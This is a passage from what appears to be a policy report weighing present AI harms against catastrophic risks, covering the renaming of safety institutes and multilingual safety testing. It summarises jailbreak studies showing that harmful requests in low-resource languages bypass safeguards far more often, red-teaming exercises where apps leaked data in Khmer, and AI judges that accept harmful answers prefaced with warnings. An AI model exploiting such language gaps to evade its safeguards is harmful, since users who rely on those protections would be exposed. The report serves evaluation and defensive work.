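This distinction differs from the one between catastrophic and present harms. Deepfake abuse depends on what a model can do, and is already happening. The failure of an AI system controlling a national power grid is a deployment risk, and could be catastrophic. An institute that tests only models can therefore miss catastrophic harms as well as present ones.

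Orembo calls worries about frontier models legitimate, but wants safety institutes to measure deployment risks too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues that existential risks deserve some attention, but that people should question ranking them first. It asks whose lives and livelihoods that ranking protects.

Developing countries nevertheless have a large stake in preventing catastrophe because, as Wiaterek and colleagues point out, they have the least money to recover. An epidemic started with AI's help would cross borders. By the end of 2021 only about a tenth of Africans were fully vaccinated against Covid-19, compared with most people in rich countries, and a future vaccine might be distributed just as unevenly. These countries also have little control over the foreign companies that build frontier models. Some African researchers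 already work on AI safety. Okolo mentions a group in Cape Town and the ILINA Program, which runs seminars and fellowships for African researchers.

### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines.

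Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much impact they would have. If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, participants who saw them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
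|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, from 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, from 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). It is the only result that suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Averaging the two impact results gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real. The existential headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely.

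The study's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The design also leaves out part of what critics mean by distraction. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants directly about immediate harms, and the question itself drew attention to those harms, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page or a minister with an hour for AI has to leave something out. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the study does not show the effect of years of coverage. It also included no officials or funders deciding how to spend their time or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects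 on agendas, funding and regulation.

Government actions in late 2023 give mixed evidence. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. At the Bletchley Park summit two days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. An international summit may have good reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, but someone then has to address the other dangers within each country.

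Attention to catastrophe and to present harms may rise together for another reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success brought more investment in AI, which made people worry more about where AI was heading. It acknowledges that talk of catastrophe could distract people if it concerned only imaginary future systems and dismissed current harms.

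Concern about present harms might help those who worry most about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that concern rises when campaigners discuss jobs, relationships and mental health. A voter who wants AI companies to answer for a chatbot's effect on children may also support outside testing of frontier models. But that voter may consider the problem solved once chatbots have age limits.

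### Money and staff

Charitable funding for work on AI's present harms did not collapse when the risk of extinction from AI became prominent. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects.

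These figures count against the claim that funders simply moved their money to catastrophic risk. They do not show how much the same groups would have received otherwise, and the foundations may have chosen some grants before the extinction statement appeared. General interest in AI was also growing so fast that funding for both causes could rise.

Governments have divided their funding less evenly between catastrophic risks and present harms. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* puts funding for the British institute, which concentrates on frontier models, at £100 million through 2030. The British government offered up to £400,000 when it launched its Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI, in 2023. The comparison exaggerates the difference because other regulators also deal with discrimination out of their ordinary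 budgets. It still suggests that ministers saw more need for a new institution to address risks from frontier models than to address bias.

Whether the institute took money from work on bias depends on what ministers would have funded without it. They might have spent the £100 million on research into discrimination, on something unrelated to AI, or not at all. Work on catastrophic risks and work on bias compete for some staff, but not all. A virologist who tests whether a model helps to make a pathogen would not otherwise be studying credit scores, but both kinds of work need engineers who can build reliable tests.

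### What the institutes are for

Competition is easier to see in the tasks governments give their institutes. All three bodies in the table dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

| Body | First name | Later name | Main focus after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and risks from the models themselves |
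| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | National security testing, voluntary standards and competition with foreign AI |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | Shared methods for evaluating advanced AI |

The British announcement was the most explicit about what the institute would leave out. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on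 society, disagreed. He said the government risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed after promising that its own institute would help tackle them.

Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) said the technology department would address bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle also left open the possibility that danger could come from AI models themselves, not only from people who misuse them.

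The institute's focus had been fairly narrow before this. Its director, Oliver Ilott, said in 2024 that one body responsible for every AI risk would be "like duplicating government itself". Digital Watch describes the narrow focus as a deliberate choice to concentrate on frontier harms. Ilott's reasoning makes sense, since investigating unfair hiring takes different skills and legal powers from studying nerve agents. But dividing the work protects people only if the other bodies have enough money and authority. A competition for new ideas does not give them the power to order an employer to stop using a biased tool.

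Britain's change favoured harms caused by an adversary, whether or not they were already happening, so it did not simply replace present harms with catastrophic risks. The institute's new criminal misuse team took on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are a present harm, and its remit includes fraud. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety covers harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. A criminal who clones someone's voice is therefore a security problem, but a careless employer whose software rejects older applicants is not.

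The shift also raised concerns unrelated to bias. AI Now (2025), a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, criticised the closer ties with defence and warned that frontier AI could itself create security weaknesses if the armed forces and intelligence agencies used it.

In the United States, Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to represent American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. On that reading, neither side of the dispute over priorities won. The institute's listed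 tasks include neither discrimination nor the loss of human control.

The institute's name changed again after Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI. The institute's tasks, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost the same as in 2025, so the new name does not mean it now focuses on AI far beyond human abilities.

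The institute's work is somewhat broader than its mission suggests. Its parent standards agency, NIST, lists guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and test models, and an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. The guidance could help with a loss of control. The agreement gives the institute a role in deployment, which could include checking for ordinary errors.

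The international network replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name. The UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, called public trust vital to adoption. Kenya is the network's only African member. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members completed guidance for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute has examined how to test a whole AI system under realistic conditions, instead of only the model inside it. Such testing is close to what Orembo wants, but it still needs somebody who knows how a particular welfare office or hospital works.

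### When one aim harms the other

Even a government with unlimited money and staff would face some conflicts, because a measure against one danger can increase another. If a developer keeps records of conversations for longer, it may be able to trace someone planning an attack, but a leak of those records could expose patients' illnesses. Identity checks can keep out some criminals, but they also exclude people without official documents.

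Withholding a model's weights keeps dangerous abilities from attackers, but it leaves more power with the developer and makes it harder for outsiders to study the model for bias or adapt it to a local language. Publishing the weights eases these problems but makes the dangerous abilities available to attackers. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed considered concentrated power one of the most severe risks, so a strict access policy could reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another.

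Other measures serve only one aim but do no damage to the other, and some serve both.

| Measure | Against present harms | Against catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns of wrong advice or unfair refusals | Reveals near misses, such as an AI agent escaping a test |
| Access for independent testers | Lets them look for errors that affect particular groups | Lets them look for dangerous abilities |
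| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps staff report hidden error rates | Helps staff report hidden test results |
| Power to suspend a product | Stops a faulty diagnostic tool | Stops a dangerous model, if copies have not spread |
| Right to appeal a decision | Helps someone who wrongly lost a benefit | Does little |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Does little | Keeps a dangerous model from attackers |

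Measures that could address both catastrophic risks and present harms will not do so automatically. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 5,000 people an average of 400 each, a total of 2 million. If the law requires a report only when an incident costs more than 1 million, and officials treat each refusal as a separate incident, nobody has to report anything. A good reporting system would count related cases together and accept complaints from affected people as well as reports from developers. It would also record near misses, which may cause no losses and so never reach the reporting threshold.

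### Proposals for a joint agenda

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division between the two camps a mistake and asked researchers to pay more attention to the connections between their concerns. For example, rules that make companies explain and answer for today's systems could give regulators practice before more powerful systems arrive. This is a good reason to start with present harms, but the practice may not transfer. An official who can investigate biased hiring software may not be ready to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.

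Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the camps agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. Philosophers and lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement. One official might vote for an incident-reporting law because of unfair refusals, and another because of rogue agents. Stix and Maas accept that such an agreement is a stopgap that may suddenly break down, and that a careless one may produce only more vague principles. Such agreements are most fragile when the parties have to divide a budget or decide which incidents to investigate first, because then their reasons matter.

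In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue against the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They reviewed published research and found much work on practical problems, such as making models harder to fool and easier to understand. They warn that focusing exclusively on extinction can drive away researchers who want safe AI but doubt predictions of extinction. A broad definition of AI safety wins more support, but it can also let a government claim to work on safety while neglecting the harms it finds inconvenient. Each institute therefore still needs to specify which harms it covers.

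The two concerns would be more closely connected if present harms could add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive disaster, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, with social and ethical harms that accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity. For example, false information could weaken a government's response to an epidemic.

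Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast a society repairs them. Suppose a country begins with 20 units of public trust and cannot govern itself with fewer than 10. If fraud and false information destroy 3 units a year and its institutions rebuild 2, trust falls to 10 after ten years. If they rebuild 3, trust stays at 20. This makes Orembo's point about weak institutions more serious, because an AI that does only temporary damage in one country could do lasting damage where institutions are weaker.

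Kasirzadeh shows that work on present harms can reduce existential risk, but nobody knows at what point accumulated harms would cause a collapse. If every social harm might eventually contribute to one, the argument gives officials little help in choosing which to address. Work on sudden disasters remains just as necessary, because a country with excellent courts and newspapers could still suffer an engineered epidemic.

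### Which harms matter to adoption?

The argument that safety increases adoption seems to fit present harms better than catastrophic risks. A clinic may reject a chatbot that gives wrong advice, but it has little reason to ask whether the model could help a terrorist. However, how well the argument fits also depends on who is harmed.

| | Harm to buyers or their customers | Harm to other people |
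|---|---|---|
| Present harm | A clinic's chatbot misses a stroke | Hiring software rejects older applicants |
| Catastrophic risk | AI that runs a power grid fails across the country | Someone uses a model to start an epidemic |

Buyers have the strongest reason to pay for protection against the harms in the middle column. They have much less reason to pay when the harm falls on other people, whether it is present or catastrophic. An employer may not notice that its software rejects good older applicants, and may even save money by using the software. Few of the Canadian firms with no plans to use AI gave bias as a reason.

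Fear of a backlash gives developers some reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but a large enough catastrophe would cause harm far worse than lost sales.

The British government said its renamed institute would boost public confidence and drive the uptake of AI. Dropping bias from the institute's work may do little damage to that goal if few buyers ask about it, but a job applicant rejected by biased software is harmed even if the bias doesn't affect sales. If officials choose safety work mainly for its effect on adoption, they are likely to do too little about both discrimination and engineered epidemics. Those who prioritize present harms and those who prioritize catastrophic risks therefore both have reason to ask governments to protect people who never chose to use AI.

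## Are AI systems tested for the people who are meant to gain access?

People who do use AI may also lack protection if nobody has tested it in their language. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. The United Nations panel found that models give unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages (those with little digital text for training or testing) than in English. A country can therefore gain access to an AI system without any evidence that the system is safe for most of the population.

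### What a test in English can miss

The panel cites machine translation errors in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Smallpox became syphilis, gonorrhoea became diabetes, and a patient's intravenous antibiotics became "intravenous insecticides". The same system could still do very well on an English test of medical knowledge, because the errors occur in translation. A nurse who speaks no Tigrinya would be unlikely to notice them.

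A word-for-word translation can also mislead. At a New Delhi summit session recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that some local languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss that the woman needs urgent care.

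Other harms are not on the list of things to test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that automated testing can search a list of known harms more thoroughly than people can, but won't reveal that the list is incomplete. When Singapore asked experts from nine Asian countries which biases worried them most, the Indian participants added caste and the South Koreans added physical appearance. A list written in California could easily leave out both. The UN panel also warned that safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits, since a scammer in East Africa might target mobile-money accounts in a local language.

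The same mistake has happened in medicine. Gaikwad cites pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. By then, hospitals had used oximeters for decades, and researchers had described the problem years earlier.

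A system tested in English can still be useful elsewhere. The panel cites studies in Kenya in which English-language AI support for clinicians improved outcomes. But the panel also describes an assistant built into a national health app that was right in 93% of first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product, so it made about half as many errors.

### Measurements by language

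*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two early attempts to measure the safety gap between languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that harmful requests got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English and 79% of the time in low-resource languages. The next year, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't seeking it.

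Gaikwad repeated this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% | 2.9% to 14.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% |
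| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |

Across the five other languages, 35 of 375 requests received unsafe answers, and a difference that large from English would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0013). But the test was much too small to rank the five languages. Tagalog might be worse than Swahili, but its result alone does not differ significantly from English by a standard two-sided test (p = 0.058).

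A program translated the requests and an AI model labelled the answers, but no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. Gaikwad considers the results consistent with the idea that safety training has narrowed the gap since 2023. That is plausible, but the two studies tested different models, GPT-4 and Llama, with different requests, so comparing them cannot show how much has changed.

A model can also seem safe because it lacks the skill to comply with a harmful request. Gaikwad included requests for copyrighted text but left them out of the results, because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. Its failure to break copyright in Yoruba was not evidence that its safeguards worked. A better model might be more dangerous in Yoruba for a while, if its Yoruba improved before its safeguards did.

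*IndicSafe* (2026) reports a much larger test of ten models in 12 South Asian languages, with 6,000 prompts per model written to suit the region's cultures. Overall, 18.7% of answers were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous, so only about half were clearly safe. Results varied widely by model. Qwen gave unsafe answers 49.5% of the time and GPT-4o 20.7%, while 84% of Grok-3's answers were safe. A ministry buying a chatbot for Hindi or Bengali speakers could therefore greatly reduce the risk by choosing a safer model, but only if it had results like these.

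Poor translation of the test could explain some of the gap between languages. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) examined this in *OmnilingualGAIA2* for AI agents, whose tests are almost all in English. They translated one such test into ten languages and attributed 55% of the resulting gap to the models. They measured how well agents completed tasks, not how safely, but their result makes it less likely that poor translation explains the whole gap.

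Developers also sell or publish filters that check a model's answers for harm. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, one now covers 17 languages and another 119. Much of the data behind them is machine-translated English safety data, so they may miss the same local harms that an English test misses.

### How large a test has to be

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of test prompts in English and 6% in another language. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The usual formula for the number of prompts in each language is:

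7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 372

The 7.84 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. The part in brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.04 is the difference to be detected. A slightly more exact formula gives about 375 prompts per language. With only 75, as in Gaikwad's test, researchers would detect this difference less than a quarter of the time.

Testing a model in twenty languages, including English, would take about 7,500 prompts. If two fluent speakers each spent three minutes on every answer, one model would take 750 hours. An institute that tested ten models four times a year would need 30,000 hours a year, or about 17 people working full time.

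Even this estimate is optimistic, because comparing 19 languages with English creates 19 chances of a false alarm. On average, about one language would appear to differ from English when none did. A stricter threshold fixes this but raises the number of prompts to about 710 per language, or 14,200 in all. Researchers can reduce that number by using the same prompts in every language and comparing the answers in pairs.

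Finding judges is harder than paying them. At $20 an hour, 750 hours of judging costs $15,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. But few countries have fluent speakers of 20 languages who also know what a safe answer looks like. If 20 countries each took one language, each would need to supply less than 38 hours of judging.

Pooling results also helps countries that share a language. If five of them each judged 75 answers separately, each would probably miss the difference between 2% and 6% of answers being unsafe. Together they would have 375 answers and a good chance of finding it, provided they had agreed on the prompts and on what counts as unsafe.

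### What the joint tests found

Governments have started to pool their tests in this way. The international network of safety institutes has published three joint exercises, beginning with a small pilot in November 2024 (not shown in the table), and Singapore has organised two regional exercises of its own.

| Exercise | Languages | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, late 2024 | English, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese | 54 experts in person and 308 people online looked for cultural bias in four models |
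| Network, February 2025 | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Institutes put up to 699 prompts per language to two open-weight models |
| Network, July 2025 | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Institutes gave two AI agents 158 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information |
| Singapore, 2026 | English and regional languages, including Khmer | More than 80 people from 14 countries tested whether simulated apps protected data |

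*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the February 2025 exercise. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore's institute ran the models, and each institute had speakers of its languages judge the answers.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to bypass them, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Since Japanese and Korean are not low-resource languages, having plenty of text in a language does not guarantee good safeguards.

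The models were sometimes safer in other languages than in English. On privacy, one model did 8 percentage points worse in English than in its best language, and the other did 14 points worse. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language.

These results are more reliable for whole languages than for single types of harm. It takes about 250 prompts per language to tell a model with 85% acceptable answers from one with 75%. The full set was large enough, but three of the five categories had only 100 prompts, and some languages had only part of the set. To count as acceptable, an answer had to be both relevant and safe, so an unacceptable answer was not necessarily dangerous.

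#### Can AI do the judging?

The institutes also had an AI model judge every answer, which would save most of those 750 hours if it worked. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the AI judge accepted because of the warning.

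Errors like these can hide the difference that a test is meant to detect. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is 2% in English and 6% in Telugu, but the AI judge catches all of them in English and only half in Telugu. The Telugu rate then looks like 3%. Detecting the difference between 2% and 3% takes about 3,800 prompts per language, compared with 375 for 2% and 6%, and the test would still badly understate the problem. A cheaper approach is to have the AI judge every answer and people check a random sample in each language, so that researchers can estimate and correct the AI's errors.

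The July 2025 exercise had the same trouble with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent could fail either by doing something harmful or by refusing a harmless task, so a developer could not get a good score by making the agent refuse everything. Two AI models, one of which officially supported only English, judged the agents and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

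Human judges need to know local law as well as the language. In the February exercise, Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for a Hong Kong audience but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had already expired in Canada, so there was nothing wrong with helping.

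#### Singapore's exercises

*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), by IMDA, Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, describes a regional exercise held in late 2024. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures. Participants acted as ordinary users and tried to find stereotypes about their own countries, first in English and then in a regional language. Trained judges accepted 1,335 examples of bias from the half-day in-person event and 1,887 from the online event. In the in-person event, 86.1% of the examples took only one prompt.

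Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the examples from the in-person event (about 926), and English for 30.6% (about 409). These are shares of the successful prompts, not how often prompts succeeded, so they don't show that the models were more than twice as biased in regional languages. If participants had tried 5,000 prompts in regional languages and 2,000 in English, for example, the models would have failed on 18.5% of the regional-language prompts and 20.4% of the English ones. IMDA also warns that participants' language skills affected the split.

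The exercise was more useful for finding out what to test. Each country's experts chose their three main concerns, which varied widely between countries. Geography was a main concern in China, Indonesia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, for example, but not in Japan or India. A country could use such a list to write a few hundred prompts, then measure rates properly with a larger test.

In 2026 Singapore moved from testing models to testing apps, a good change because most people use AI through apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that apps tended to leak protected data more quickly in languages their developers had not tuned them for. One participant needed more than an hour in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. One person's results prove little, especially if the first attempt helped with the second. An IMDA official told GovInsider (*Tricking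 GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*) that safeguards which seem robust in English "can quietly fail when users switch languages".

### Who controls the tests?

A country can take part in a joint test without becoming able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who gets to do safety work, based on the network's three exercises and 12 African projects that evaluated AI. Adan and Wiaterek had earlier argued that safety helps innovation in developing countries.

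In every joint exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya began by judging and analysing answers in Swahili. In the July 2025 exercise it also wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, so risks that matter in Kenya entered an international test. The published records do not show Kenya running a model in any exercise, but they do not show Canada running one either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred to specialise in languages.

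The African projects had a similar problem. Researchers from Masakhane, an African network for language technology, designed a test called Uhura and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Another project, AfroBench, covered 64 African languages using credits from two companies. Credits run out, and a company can decline to renew them. Adan and colleagues do not report that any company interfered with a result, but researchers who depend on credits face pressure similar to that on Gujarat's auditors.

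Only two of the 12 projects were highly independent by the study's standards. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, paid for its computing with a grant, and a South African team used its universities' own computers and volunteers. The study's definition of independence includes being able to run tests, so teams with their own computing could be expected to score well. The more useful finding is that designing a test was never enough by itself to make a project highly independent.

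More computers would not always solve the problem. In one project, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans of unborn babies, and a team led from Barcelona tested AI on the scans using a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals could have afforded the card, but they lacked the trained staff, the institutional support and a say in the research.

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models, lead at least part of the work, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tests later. This would take longer than letting one experienced institute do everything. But when a developer released a new model, a country that could rerun the test would not have to wait for the next international exercise.

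### Ways to supply the missing tests

Most developing countries will not have their own safety institute soon. The table compares four ways of getting tests to them.

| Approach | Who pays | Who gets access to the models | What remains untested locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| An African Union institute | Not settled; probably African governments and donors | Its staff could run open-weight models freely, but would need developers' consent for unreleased closed ones | Most of Africa's languages, and how each clinic or office uses AI |
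| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Probably donors, through grants to its members | Members can use released models, but have no right to see others | Languages and uses outside its projects |
| Recognition of other countries' tests | The developer or government that paid for the first test | Only the original tester | Whatever local languages, laws and uses the first test left out |
| UN fund and capacity network | Governments and other contributors | Nobody automatically | Everything, until a local body uses the help to run tests |

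#### A regional institute

Orembo proposes an institute that would work through the African Union and share scarce experts among its members. It would draw on civil society groups, which often hear about harm before it appears in any official record. *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026), published in Ghana's Business & Financial Times, likewise called for African governments and businesses to develop the ability to evaluate AI independently.

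Countries could save a lot by sharing an institute. If a basic institute costs 2 million a year, 54 countries would pay 108 million for one each. A shared institute at 5 million, plus 100,000 for local testers in each country, would cost 10.4 million. The local testers are essential because staff in one capital would know little about how a clinic elsewhere uses a chatbot.

The plan is weaker on access to unreleased models. Existing institutes test these models through voluntary agreements. None of the 12 African projects had such access, so their results came after developers had decided to release the models. Developers would at least find it harder to ignore a single African institute than separate requests from 54 countries. The institute could also start with open-weight models, which it could test without anyone's permission. Gaikwad's whole test ran on an ordinary computer in about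 two hours.

Even a well-funded institute would have to choose among languages. A speaker at the New Delhi session said Africa has more than 2,000, of which Masakhane was working on 50. Testing one model in those 50 would take about 18,750 prompts. It would make sense to start with languages that have many speakers whom AI companies already serve, and with uses where a mistake could kill someone.

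#### The Global South Network

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began work at the same summit in February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center for AI Governance. It announced five projects:

- tests of how well AI works in many languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents;
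- guidance for governments that buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs;
- a study of whether AI health tools help clinicians.

The guidance for buyers may do the most to make test results lead to safer products, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a product that fails the tests. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the session that "there is no penalty of not being safe", but losing a government contract would be a penalty.

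The network's members work close to the people who use AI, but they cannot give orders to developers. At the summit, AI companies made a voluntary commitment to share usage data and support multilingual tests, which may help the members somewhat. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, pointed out that several similar networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. If each network tests Hindi and Swahili with its own prompts, they will repeat the easiest part of the work and still leave out hundreds of languages.

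#### Recognising foreign tests

Accepting another country's test results is the cheapest option, and IMDA hopes a common method will let countries do this. As the clinic example showed, relying on another country's tests works better for dangers such as biological weapons than for medical advice.

Recognition would be safer if every published test came with a list of what it left out. Gaikwad recommends listing the languages, legal systems and settings that a test does and does not represent. A ministry in Tanzania could then see that a Kenyan test covered Swahili but not Tanzanian law or treatment guidelines, and pay only to test what was missing. Without such a list, the ministry would have to repeat the whole test or trust that nothing important was missing.

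Orembo warns that countries which cannot test for themselves remain dependent on evidence from elsewhere. A country that accepts foreign test results is still dependent, but it can limit this by rerunning a small random part of each test. The rerun would reveal large-scale carelessness or dishonesty by the tester, but it would not detect small differences between languages.

#### The UN's proposals

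Guterres told delegates in Geneva that he would soon recommend a Global Fund for AI, to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network that would share knowledge about building AI capacity. Guterres called public investment in such capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" compared with private spending on AI infrastructure, which was close to half a trillion dollars in 2025.

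The fund could pay for ongoing testing, which grants and credits do not. A single grant can pay for 7,500 prompts, but the results go out of date when the developer updates the model. Adan and colleagues looked for a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and dedicated computing power for testing AI, and found no African body whose published records showed all three. Kenya's institute came closest, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate.

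But the fund would be for AI in general, so testing would have to compete with other uses of the money. Opening a data centre brings a minister publicity, while a good test may only give a reason not to buy something. Contributors could reserve a fixed share for evaluation. They could also ask developers that benefit from the fund's spending to give the centres access to their models, since neither proposal Guterres described would secure that access by itself.

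### What to do about untested languages

Local testing can increase adoption. In the earlier example, a diagnostic tool that had passed a foreign test had only about a 58% chance of working locally, so the clinic declined to buy it. If a local test could perfectly identify the tools that work there, the clinic would buy only those and gain 100 from each, and adoption of tools that passed the foreign test would rise from zero to about 58%.

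If a rule required developers to test every language before offering it, the fixed cost could lead some of them to drop languages with few paying customers. Speakers of those languages would then use a chatbot in English, or put their questions through the kind of translation that confused antibiotics with insecticides.

The UN panel reaches the narrower and better conclusion that AI is not ready for high-stakes use in a language until someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for that language and culture. For example, a health ministry could let its staff use a chatbot in Tigrinya to draft letters, but not for prescriptions until Tigrinya speakers had tested it.

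## How do national strategies combine safety, adoption and inclusion?

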